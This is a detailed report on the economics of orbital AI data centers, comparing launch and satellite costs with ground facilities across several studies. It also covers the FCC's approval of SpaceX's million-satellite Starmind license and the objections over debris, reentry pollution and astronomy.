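Google also has a financial interest in SpaceX's success. TechRadar reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since issued new shares, so the percentage is probably lower now. Google has reportedly discussed using SpaceX to launch future Suncatcher satellites. If cheap launches make SpaceX more valuable, Alphabet will gain as a shareholder even if Google pays SpaceX for launches.

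Other AI companies that followed Google's approach would test the parts that do not depend on Starship, such as chips, cooling and laser links, while putting nearly all new capacity on the ground. If launch prices stay high, Google will have lost little. If launch prices fall on Musk's schedule, Google will have chips and links tested in orbit but will still need to design a full-size satellite and build a factory to produce it. SpaceX plans to have its own factory running by late 2027, the same year Google expects to test its first link between two satellites.

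## What computing in orbit would cost compared with the ground

Google's figure of $200 per kilogram comes from comparing the cost of launching a satellite with a data center's electricity bill. A company deciding where to put its chips has other costs to compare. It buys the chips in either case. On the ground, it also pays for a building with power and cooling equipment, and then for electricity and staff. In orbit, it pays for a satellite and a launch, gets its power free, and must replace the whole satellite after about five years.

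In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) priced these items for a small data center deployed in 2026, with 16 Nvidia B300 processors drawing 30.5 kilowatts. They wrote for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the cost model behind their figures. The table gives the cost of a GPU-hour, which is the use of one processor for one hour.

| Cost per GPU-hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
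| Chips, servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operations, including electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total after allowing for failures and interruptions | $2.49 | $10.91 |

Computing in orbit costs more than four times as much as on the ground, almost entirely because of the launch and the satellite. The launch costs $1.6 million and the satellite about $1.5 million, while the equivalent building and equipment on the ground cost $382,000. The owner can also spread the cost of the building over 15 years but must recover the cost of the satellite in five.

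Even if launch were free, the orbital version would cost about $2.5 million including chips, compared with $1.4 million on the ground. Closing the gap would require a much cheaper satellite.

The first row differs, even though the equipment is nearly the same, because Nishball and colleagues assume that investors want a 15% annual return on a risky project in orbit and 10.3% on a data center on the ground. The higher return adds about $0.19 to each GPU-hour, nearly as much as the ground data center's entire operating cost. Until investors consider satellites about as safe as data centers on the ground, the cost of capital could cancel out most of the benefit of free sunlight.

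### The launch price that matches an electricity bill

A simple calculation shows how cheap launches must be before free sunlight pays for them. It uses four assumptions:

- The chips draw one kilowatt continuously for five years, or 43,800 hours.
- Electricity on the ground costs $0.07 per kilowatt-hour. This is close to the figure in van Berkel (2026), *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, which puts the energy bill of a one-gigawatt data center at about $0.6 billion a year.
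- The satellite supplies 100 kilowatts per tonne, as in Musk's memo, so each kilowatt weighs 10 kilograms.
- No other costs count on either side.

The electricity costs 43,800 × $0.07, or about $3,070. Launching 10 kilograms costs the same amount at $307 per kilogram. A heavier satellite needs a cheaper launch:

| Power per tonne | Mass per kilowatt | Launch price that matches the electricity bill |
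|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (Musk's memo) | 10 kg | $307 per kg |
| 70 kW (SpaceX's figure for AI1) | 14.3 kg | $215 per kg |
| 50 kW | 20 kg | $153 per kg |
| 25 kW | 40 kg | $77 per kg |

The price of electricity matters just as much. Nishball and colleagues estimate that power generated on site costs $0.11 to $0.17 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, five years of electricity costs about $4,800 to $7,400 per kilowatt, and the break-even launch price at 100 kilowatts per tonne rises to between $480 and $745 per kilogram. Musk's case is therefore stronger against a gas-powered site in Texas than against one with cheap grid power.

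### Adding the building, the satellite and the chips

The calculation leaves out costs on both sides. A data center on the ground uses extra electricity for cooling and power conversion, 35% on top of what the chips draw in the SemiAnalysis model. It also needs a building and electrical equipment, at about $12,500 per kilowatt. One third of that belongs to the first five years of a 15-year life. With chips at Forethought's price, the ground costs per kilowatt over five years, before interest and staff, are:

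| Item | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25,600 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $4,200 |
| Electricity | $4,100 |
| Total | $33,900 |

To match this total, an orbital operator could spend $8,300 per kilowatt on everything except the chips. Forethought allows 38% extra for failed chips over five years, which reduces the budget to about $6,000. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a launch at $307 per kilogram would take $3,070 of that, leaving less than $3,000 per kilowatt for the satellite. The SemiAnalysis satellite costs about $49,000 per kilowatt at 2026 prices. At 50 kilowatts per tonne, the launch alone would use up the budget.

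These differences are much smaller as a share of the total cost once the chips are included. Dropping from 100 to 50 kilowatts per tonne doubles the launch cost, but the extra $3,070 is only 9% of the total cost on the ground. Free electricity would save a company only 12%. A buyer who badly needs capacity might therefore accept an inefficient satellite, but one looking to save money has little to gain from orbit even if everything works.

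### What a launch costs now

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or $3,360 per kilogram. A customer whose satellites don't fill the rocket pays more per kilogram. Forethought puts the present cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, and Nishball and colleagues put it at $1,400 to $1,800.

The figures differ partly because some are prices SpaceX charges and others are its own launch costs, which ARK Invest put at about $1,000 per kilogram. Even the lowest is more than three times the $307 in the simple calculation.

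Estimates of Starship's launch costs depend mainly on how often SpaceX can reuse each rocket. Forethought assumes that a new Starship costs $90 million, $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship. Operations add $5 million per flight at first and less as SpaceX gains experience. If SpaceX reused the booster ten times but threw away each ship, a launch would cost about $228 per kilogram. The estimates fall quickly if SpaceX reuses both stages. Forethought calculated them for a payload of 150 tonnes, and the last column adjusts them to the 100 tonnes that V3 is designed to carry.

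| Flights per stage | Cost per flight | Per kg at 150 tonnes | Per kg at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| 50 | $4.8 million | $32 | $48 |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

These are SpaceX's own costs. At the 75% margin that Google's researchers considered, outside customers would pay $560 per kilogram for a flight that cost SpaceX $140 per kilogram.

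Starship's record does not yet support any row of the table. Each of its two orbital flights carried 26 Starlink satellites, about 52 tonnes if each satellite weighs the two tonnes that van Berkel lists. On Forethought's figures, a flight with two new stages costs $95 million, or about $1,800 per kilogram, which is no cheaper than Falcon 9. Test flights are a poor guide to later costs, and SpaceX has now caught a ship after a flight to orbit, but it has not yet flown the same ship to orbit twice.

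Falcon 9's record partly supports the first two rows. Its boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record was 33 when Forethought wrote. But those boosters never reach orbit. A Starship returning from orbit is exposed to temperatures above 1,400 °C, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". If the ship needs weeks of repairs after each flight, the $5 million figure for operations will be too low.

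### How much a kilowatt weighs

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked out the mass of an orbital data center from its components. His paper of May 1, Turyshev (2026), *Orbital Data Centers*, considers a one-megawatt satellite in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight:

| Component | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Solar arrays | 16.9 kg |
| Radiators | 12.5 kg |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding, communications and chip packaging | 5–30 kg |
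| Total | 34–59 kg |

This total corresponds to 17 to 29 kilowatts per tonne, compared with Musk's figure of 100. The solar arrays alone weigh more than Musk's figure allows for the entire satellite. Turyshev's assumption that they produce 100 watts per kilogram is not especially pessimistic, since it is twice what Gaalema and colleagues estimated for SpaceX's newest internet satellites. Gaalema's design reaches Musk's figure, but only with parts that do not exist yet.

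Turyshev then asks how much an operator can afford to pay for each kilogram. Orbit can compete when:

(launch price + construction cost) × mass per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ cost of a ground facility per kilowatt

The comparison excludes chips because they are needed both in orbit and on the ground. Turyshev puts the cost of a ground facility at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on its location, cooling and electrical equipment. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would match that if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, and communications and operations cost nothing. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations would lower both figures by $25 per kilogram.

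Judging by its launch cost, the SemiAnalysis satellite weighs about a tonne, and it costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram to build. Even without launch costs, that would exceed Turyshev's upper limit.

Two of his simplifications have opposite effects. He leaves electricity out of this test, and including the $3,070 from the simple calculation would raise the allowance by $77 per kilogram. He also counts the full price of a building on the ground that will outlast several satellites. Counting only a third of that price would lower the allowance to between $83 and $333 per kilogram. With both changes, it is about $160 to $410 per kilogram, stricter than his published range.

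Failures tighten the limit further. If satellites fail at a steady rate of 10% a year, each unit of computing delivered over five years costs 27% more, and at 20% it costs 58% more. Turyshev does not forecast when anyone will meet his condition, but concludes that general orbital computing for customers on Earth will be competitive only in narrow circumstances.

### When the totals meet

Forethought modeled the complete cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, on the ground and in orbit, with the same chips in every case. It spread the cost of buildings and power equipment on the ground over 20 years, but assumed that everything in orbit would be worth nothing after five.

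| Scenario | Total | Without chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
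| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Forethought concludes that computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground if launches cost about $100 per kilogram. At $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid solar power on the ground, but an orbital data center would still cost 28% more overall than one connected to the grid. Excluding the chips, it would cost almost twice as much.

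In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each deliver about four gigawatts. Forethought doesn't state the power per tonne, but this works out to roughly 24 kilowatts, very close to Turyshev's estimate. Part of the weight comes from making the solar arrays about 50% larger at the start than the chips need, because Forethought expects cheap silicon cells to lose 8% of their output each year.

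The two studies therefore have similar estimates of mass but very different satellite prices. In Forethought's $100 case, the satellite, its launch and the allowance for failures cost $9,400 per kilowatt in total, less than a fifth of the cost of the satellite alone in the SemiAnalysis example. SpaceX builds thousands of satellites a year and should be able to make them for much less than a small operator in 2026, but no one has yet mass-produced a satellite full of AI chips. Besides lower launch prices, Forethought's two cheaper cases assume servers 17% and 54% lighter than those on the ground, so a launch price of $100 per kilogram would not produce the saving by itself.

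Forethought expects computing in orbit to match the cost of computing on the ground between 2029 and 2031 if Starship stays on schedule, but it expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030. In its slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030, and operators launch four gigawatts in 2031. In its fast scenario, SpaceX starts launching its new Starlink satellites on Starship in 2026 and makes the rocket rapidly reusable by 2027, which puts up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. SpaceX began launching those satellites on Starship in September.

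### What the satellites could sell

Van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, is more optimistic about launch costs. He accepts Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, so putting one gigawatt into orbit would cost $2 billion. He calls this modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt data center on the ground.

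The comparison is incomplete because he leaves out the cost of the satellites. His mass figure is also doubtful. He lists SpaceX's newest internet satellite at two tonnes and 100 kilowatts of solar power, which is 50 kilowatts per tonne without a rack of chips and a larger radiator. At 50 kilowatts per tonne, the launch would cost $4 billion.

The paper's main contribution concerns the kind of work the satellites could do. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites flying in formation. He imagines cutting each network in half and asks how much data could cross the gap every second:

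| Network | Data crossing the middle |
|---|---|
| 8,000 racks on the ground | 28,800 terabytes per second |
| 8,000 satellites in a cube, each linked to six neighbors | 10 terabytes per second |
| 8,000 satellites in a flat grid, each linked to four neighbors | 2.25 terabytes per second |

Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 calculations for every byte that has to pass from one half of the system to the other. The cube in orbit could therefore sustain about 5 exaflops (5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second), compared with 2,000 exaflops for the building on the ground. Training would take at least 400 times as long on the same number of chips. Google proposes replacing today's 100-gigabit laser links with ones 100 times faster, which would raise the cube's limit to 500 exaflops at best, a quarter of the building's rate. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is an optimistic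 estimate of when training the largest models in orbit will become affordable.

He sees better prospects for inference on single satellites, so the fair comparison on cost is with data centers that run inference.

These limits apply to links between satellites, and Turyshev calculated a separate limit for the link to the ground. He starts with a laser that can send 200 gigabits per second, but a satellite is in view of a ground station only about a fifth of the time. With four stations that each have clear skies half the time, at least one is clear 94% of the time. Limited visibility, clouds and transmission overhead reduce the average rate to about 26 gigabits per second. A 100-kilowatt satellite running at 80% of capacity could then exchange up to 148 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour its chips use. A one-megawatt satellite with the same laser could exchange only a tenth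 as much per kilowatt-hour.

Text needs very little data, although Turyshev concludes that interactive services are poor candidates for orbit. In SemiAnalysis tests, a B300 produced about 5,100 tokens per second, or nearly 10 million tokens per kilowatt-hour. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.04 gigabytes. A chatbot's answers would therefore use less than a three-thousandth of the smaller satellite's data limit. Prompts, images and video would add to this, and software that constantly reads from databases on the ground could reach the limit. For ordinary chat, the cost of the satellite is a much bigger obstacle than the capacity of its data link.

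### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the three studies with the SemiAnalysis forecast. The power per tonne for Forethought and for Nishball and colleagues comes from their launch figures.

| Study | Launch price at which orbit competes | Power per tonne | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | $250–1,000 per kg, including construction of the satellite | 25 kW | None given |
| Van Berkel | None given; he assumes $200 per kg | 100 kW | None given |
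| Forethought | About $100 per kg | About 24 kW | 2029–2031, if Starship stays on schedule |
| Nishball and colleagues | None given; they expect about $250 per kg from Starship | About 30 kW in 2026 | About 2040 |

Turyshev's limit looks higher than Forethought's, but it covers the cost of the satellite as well as the launch. If the launch costs $100 per kilogram, $150 to $900 per kilogram is left for construction. Van Berkel is optimistic about inference largely because he assumes Musk's mass figure is correct, and his paper is better evidence about networks than about costs.

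The ten-year gap between Forethought and SemiAnalysis is harder to explain, because both expect Starship to become much cheaper. SemiAnalysis starts with a far more expensive satellite, assumes a higher cost of capital, and expects operators to solve the problems of radiation and failing chips only gradually. It forecasts that orbit will cost about 30% more than the ground by the early 2030s, which is close to Forethought's figure for a launch price of $250. The two forecasts are therefore closer than their dates suggest. When the cost of orbit is falling slowly toward the cost of the ground, a small change in either can move the date they become equal by years.

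SemiAnalysis also describes an "Elon Musk" scenario, in which data center construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. In that scenario, the cost of computing in orbit comes close to the cost on the ground by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground becomes more expensive.

The consulting firm BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, and expects it to still cost about 1.5 times as much in ten years. Bain & Company, another consulting firm, estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would cost about 50% more than the ground equivalent today, and thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s.

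Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) expects truly large systems in the mid-2030s, but GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), published in April, reports only that companies and governments plan to deploy "some data center satellites" by then. The agency considers cooling on this scale unproven and notes that large data centers would need bigger solar arrays than any yet assembled in space.

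### What a year's head start is worth

A company might choose orbit while it still costs more than the ground if it could get computing capacity sooner. Nishball and colleagues estimate that AI data centers bring in $12 million to $13 million a year per megawatt. They value opening a 200-megawatt site six months early at $400 million to $500 million, after allowing for costs and the timing of payments. If the value grows in proportion to time, opening a full year early is worth $4 million to $5 million per megawatt, or $4,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt.

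That is more than the entire electricity bill in the simple calculation, so it changes the break-even launch price considerably:

| | 100 kW per tonne | 25 kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the electricity bill | $307 per kg | $77 per kg |
| With capacity one year sooner | $707–807 per kg | $177–202 per kg |

Forethought estimates that a grid-connected data center costs $37,600 per kilowatt over five years, and a company could justify paying 11–13% more than that total to have it a year sooner. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, an orbital data center costs 28% more, so it would have to be ready two to three years sooner to justify the extra cost. In the SemiAnalysis example for 2026, orbit requires almost $90,000 more investment per kilowatt, which no head start could recover during a satellite's five-year life.

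Data centers commonly wait two or three years for power. Nishball and colleagues report that connecting to the grid takes about seven years in practice in parts of Virginia. A developer that cannot wait can build its own gas plant, which raises the cost of a data center from $12–15 million per megawatt to $15–20 million. The extra $3 million to $5 million per megawatt is about what a year's head start is worth. An orbital data center would therefore have to be faster or cheaper to build than one with its own gas plant, and for now only the gas plant is available. The comparison would change if turbines sold out or if local governments stopped approving them.

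The better long-term argument that data centers could be deployed faster in orbit is that they wouldn't need local permits. Each data center on the ground needs its own approvals, and Forethought cites an industry count of $98 billion in US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals mainly with a few federal agencies and can then launch the same design thousands of times.

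Those agencies can also delay putting data centers in orbit. In May 2026, Forethought counted federal approvals for at most 145 Starship launches a year from all sites, enough to carry about half a gigawatt of computing. At that rate, launching a gigawatt would take about two years, even if SpaceX carried nothing else. Forethought thinks regulators would have to raise the limit at least 35-fold before orbit could provide a substantial share of the world's computing.

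Speed is also less valuable if the main shortage is of chips rather than data center space. Nishball and colleagues argue that this is now the case, and expect enough space in 2027 for all the AI chips that manufacturers can produce. AI companies' search for small sites in September suggests that usable space was still scarce in 2026. But if the forecast is right, a company would gain no time by putting its chips in orbit in 2027, because it could start running them on the ground just as soon.

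Some customers may have reasons other than speed to pay more for computing in orbit. BCG suggests that these customers could include governments and companies whose data must not cross national borders. Forethought thinks a valuable AI model would also be safer from theft in orbit than in a building, because no employee or intruder could physically reach the machines. However, the satellites would be easier to destroy, and attackers could still break in through the ground stations that control them.

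## The US license and the objections to a million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC to fly up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. It filed to sell shares two months later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice of February 4, opened the plan to public comment and listed the rules that SpaceX wanted waived. SpaceX asked to be exempt from launch deadlines and from posting a bond. It also asked the FCC to consider its application outside a "processing round", in which companies that want the same radio frequencies apply together.

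By the March 6 deadline, the satellite internet company Viasat, the American Astronomical Society (AAS) and Amazon's satellite business, Leo, had petitioned the FCC to deny the application. The Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, asked for a more thorough review. On March 11, Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, wrote on X that Amazon should worry about missing its own launch deadline instead of "filing petitions against companies that are putting thousands of satellites in orbit". SpaceX quoted the post in its March 16 reply, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

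The FCC's Space Bureau approved the application on November 25 in a 14-page order, DA 26-1273, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). Staff made the decision without a vote by the commissioners. *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the order grants part of the application and defers the rest. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals, including Blue Origin's.

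### What SpaceX may launch now

The order allows six bands of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km. The lower ceiling costs SpaceX little, because the highest orbit in the sample layout it gave the FCC in March was also at 1,002 km:

| Altitude | Tilt from the equator | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | About 30° | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | 97–98° (Sun-synchronous) | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | About 30° | 249,750 |
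| 967–1,002 km | 99° (Sun-synchronous) | 253,858 |

A restriction above 600 km matters much more. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below that height, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Before launching to the other four bands, SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have the license modified. Every satellite in the March layout would fly in those four bands, so SpaceX needs another approval for almost all of its million licensed satellites. It can start with AI1, which it plans to fly at about 600 km.

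The FCC had been stricter in January, when it capped SpaceX's second-generation Starlink network at 15,000 satellites and put off a decision on 14,988 more, which would have flown above 600 km, according to SatNews (2026).

Half the satellites in the layout would not be in dawn-dusk orbits. Those in orbits tilted at 30° would spend up to about a third of the time in Earth's shadow, which weakens Musk's claim that it is always sunny in space.

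### The deadlines and Musk's dates

SpaceX did not get the exemption from deadlines it wanted, but the FCC gave it far more time than the usual rule, which would have required half the satellites by 2032 and the rest by 2035. The last column of the table assumes that each satellite weighs 2.1 tonnes and lasts five years, so SpaceX must have launched every satellite working at a given deadline within the previous five years.

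| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites in operation | Power at 120 kW each | Starship V3 flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | One flight in total |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 420 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 2,100 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 4,200 |

Each satellite must be working in its assigned orbit to count toward the deadlines. According to Riley (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*, SpaceX loses the license if it misses any of them.

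Riley reports that Musk expects the first AI1 as soon as the third quarter of 2027, six years before the FCC requires it. In August, Musk had written that it would launch in the fourth quarter. He also forecast "significant scale in 2028", seven years before SpaceX must have more than one satellite working.

The FCC's dates are deadlines and SpaceX can launch sooner, so the difference doesn't show that Musk is wrong. But even the FCC's schedule requires far more flights than SpaceX has permission to make. US agencies have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, enough to carry roughly 6,900 satellites a year if the rocket carries nothing else. SpaceX would need about three times as many flights to meet the 2035 deadline and 29 times as many to meet the final deadline.

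### What a radio license proves

The FCC licenses only the use of radio, and Starmind will use very little because it communicates by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the license covers only backup and emergency links, which operators would use to check on a satellite and send it commands if its lasers failed. SpaceX got half of the downlink frequencies it requested. The license runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

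The FCC therefore did not need to decide whether AI1 can cool its chips or compete on price with a data center in Texas. According to *Starmind: licensed, not proven*, a Satellite Insights briefing by Canales (2026), the FCC said that the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not for it to decide. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. He discloses that he used to work at Viasat, whose petition the FCC had just denied. However, his count of permitted launches matches Forethought's, and he cites four cost models that put computing in orbit at about 1.5 to more than three times the cost of computing on the ground, in line with the studies by BCG and SemiAnalysis.

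The license proves that SpaceX can get permission for a constellation of data centers. That was uncertain in January, when no US company had such approval and the FCC was withholding approval for Starlink satellites above 600 km.

### The objections and how the FCC ruled

| Who objected | Main concern | SpaceX's answer in March | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The plan is speculative and would crowd out other operators | It claims no exclusive orbits and leaves ample room | Denied the petition; its rules set no limit on a constellation's size |
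| Viasat | Radio interference and crowded orbits | It will use radio only as a backup | Denied the petition, but SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference |
| AAS | Harm to astronomy | It will try to keep satellites too faint to see easily | Denied the petition; astronomy is outside its jurisdiction |
| Secure World Foundation | Collisions, pollution and effects on the night sky | It will launch in phases and study the effects | Ordered no environmental review, but requires reports twice a year |

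Riley quotes Amazon calling the application "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX replied that a plan could not be both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition. But an unlikely plan can still hurt competition if rivals have to design their own networks around satellites that never arrive. The FCC normally requires a bond to discourage companies from licensing satellites they won't launch, but Canales reports that SpaceX did not have to post one because the agency's new rules exempt systems licensed outside a processing round. SpaceX argued more convincingly that its license would give it no priority over anyone else. It also pointed out that Amazon had launched only 180 of its 3,236 satellites and was asking for more time.

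Viasat lost its petition but got much of the protection it wanted. It had assumed that all the satellites would transmit at once, but under the license they may use radio only in emergencies and must accept interference from others.

The environmental objections were based on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study major decisions that could harm the environment. SpaceX argued that the law does not cover activities whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, such as operating and disposing of satellites in orbit. This is easier to accept for a satellite in orbit than for one that burns up in the air above the country. SpaceX also argued that the FCC already exempts satellite licenses from individual review unless opponents can show extraordinary circumstances. The FCC declined to order a review, although a million satellites would seem to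 qualify as extraordinary.

*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC found effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction. The AAS answered that no other licensing agency can take optical and infrared astronomy into account. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews rocket launches, but no US government agency licenses satellite brightness.

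### Collisions in a crowded orbit

SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It got this figure by drawing a tube one kilometer wide around each of its roughly 1,540 orbits and comparing the tubes' combined volume with the total. The arithmetic is right, but the figure measures how much room is left, while collision risk depends on traffic along the orbits that companies want to use.

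Dawn-dusk orbits are the most attractive for solar power, and they all follow the same line between day and night. In SpaceX's layout, each Sun-synchronous band has 22 rings of satellites within about 35 km of altitude. A ring at 725 km is about 44,600 km around and holds 11,131 satellites, so they fly about 4 km apart. At 7.5 km per second, each satellite reaches the position of the one ahead in about half a second.

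Satellites in the same ring move in the same direction at the same speed, which lowers the risk of collision as long as everything works. But some satellites in dawn-dusk orbits cross the equator northward at dawn and others at dusk, so they travel in opposite directions. If two companies chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would approach each other at about 15 km per second, so the companies would have to agree on separate altitudes.

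Dead satellites and debris are harder to manage because they cannot steer. A satellite that fails at 1,000 km drifts down through every busy orbit below it. Air resistance usually brings down objects below 600 km within a few years, but near 1,000 km this can take centuries. Large solar panels would shorten the time somewhat. For these reasons, the FCC wants a better plan for the higher bands.

SpaceX says that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites is inactive in orbit. At that rate, a fleet of a million would have about 100 dead satellites. However, Starlink flies low enough that failed satellites fall back fairly soon, so the count leaves out those that have already burned up. If 1% of Starmind's million satellites failed before they could leave their orbits, there would be 10,000 dead satellites, about the size of Starlink's entire fleet today.

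*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, March 2026) counts more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm across in low Earth orbit. Marcy calculates that a one-kilogram piece hitting a satellite at 10 km per second would release 50 million joules, as much as 12 kilograms of TNT. One such collision could create thousands of fragments, which could then hit other satellites. A runaway series of these collisions is called the Kessler syndrome.

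The FCC will get some evidence before the fleet grows large. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach.

### What burns up on the way down

FCC rules normally require satellites in low orbits to reenter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. If each satellite lasted five years, 200,000 satellites from a fleet of one million would reenter every year, or about 550 a day. At 2.1 tonnes each, they would bring 420,000 tonnes of material into the atmosphere a year, compared with roughly 15,000 tonnes from meteoroids. US agencies have cleared 145 Starship launches a year. Even at that rate, if each launch carried 100 tonnes of satellites, 14,500 tonnes would eventually reenter each year, almost as much as from meteoroids.

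Much of a satellite's structure is aluminum, which turns into fine particles of aluminum oxide as it burns. These particles can speed up reactions that destroy ozone. SpaceX cited two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of reentering spacecraft negligible next to other human activities, as well as a 2022 report by the US Government Accountability Office that put the effect of rocket launches on ozone far below 0.1%. Those findings are reassuring about the traffic of a few years ago but provide little evidence about the effect of hundreds of reentries a day. SpaceX acknowledged gaps in the science and promised to begin with far fewer satellites and adjust its plans based on what it measures.

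SpaceX also asked for the option of parking some of its higher satellites in disposal orbits around Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. That would keep their metal out of the atmosphere. But escaping Earth from 1,000 km requires a speed change of about 3 km per second, more than ten times the change needed to drop into the atmosphere. The FCC deferred the request because SpaceX had not supplied enough information.

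SpaceX has a stronger case on carbon emissions. A Starship burns more than 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, which produces about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it carries 7 megawatts of computing that runs for five years, supplying the same electricity from a gas plant on the ground would emit around 120,000 tonnes. Making the satellites and fuel would add to the orbital total, but probably not enough to match the gas plant's emissions. Launches raise a more serious question about the soot and water vapor that rockets leave in the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash them out.

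### How bright the satellites would be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A lower number means a brighter object, and a difference of five magnitudes means a factor of 100 in brightness. In a dark place, people can see stars down to about magnitude 6. SpaceX says it will aim for magnitude 7, the limit astronomers have asked for.

Marcy's paper predicts a far worse effect on the night sky, but from much larger satellites than SpaceX's. He calculates that solar arrays 4 km wide, each producing 5 gigawatts, would look almost as large as the Moon and outshine Venus. Dozens of them would form a chain across the sky from north to south. SpaceX's satellites will be 70 to 75 meters across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Marcy overstates how long one of his arrays would block a star. His abstract gives minutes and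 his text several seconds, but a 4 km object at orbital speed passes in about half a second.

His method is still useful. He starts with the brightness astronomers have measured for Starlink satellites and assumes that reflected light grows with panel area. The two AI1 rows below give estimates from the same method for SpaceX's design at 725 km, adjusted for its greater distance.

| Satellite | Solar panels | Magnitude |
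|---|---|---|
| Starlink V2 Mini | 105 m² | 6 to 7.5 |
| AI1, June design | About 600 m² | 4.7 to 6.2 |
| AI1, enlarged design | About 1,000 m² | 4.2 to 5.7 |
| Marcy's 5-gigawatt array | 15 km² | −7 to −5.5 |

Without further measures, people in dark places could see many of these satellites when they passed overhead. To reach magnitude 7, SpaceX would have to reduce the light that the enlarged AI1 reflects toward the ground by a factor of 3 to 13. The company is testing ways to shade the body, radiator and solar arrays or turn them away from Earth.

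Around sunset, satellites in dawn-dusk orbits would form a band roughly overhead, and about 78,000 of them would be above the horizon. As the sky darkened, the band would sink toward the west. An hour after sunset, even the closest satellites in the 725 km altitude band would be about 1,900 km away and two magnitudes fainter, usually too dim to see with the naked eye. But in summer at high latitudes, they could stay above the horizon all night.

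The half of the fleet in orbits tilted 30° to the equator would be more noticeable to people in the tropics. These satellites would pass overhead after dark and stay in sunlight for up to two hours after sunset. Near the equator, about 5,000 of them would be more than 30° above the horizon at any time.

Telescopes can detect much fainter objects, so magnitude 7 would reduce the damage to astronomers' images without preventing it. The satellites' radiators would also glow in infrared. Dimming the panels would not reduce this glow, since a satellite running 120 kilowatts of chips must give off 120 kilowatts of heat. SpaceX says there are no accepted limits for the glow and that it is working with the National Science Foundation to develop some. The FCC ruled that infrared brightness was outside the scope of a radio license.

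### From town votes to one agency

Musk argues for orbit partly on the grounds that people do not want data centers near them, as voters showed in the local ballots of November 3. The satellites have drawn opposition too. SpaceX told the FCC that so many members of the public had commented that it could not answer them individually. Bill Stewart, a New York resident who filed his own petition to deny, also ran a public campaign. He argued in *Major Legal Breakthrough & The "Smoking Gun" in Our Fight* (Stewart, 2026) that Starcloud's similar plans showed SpaceX did not deserve special treatment.

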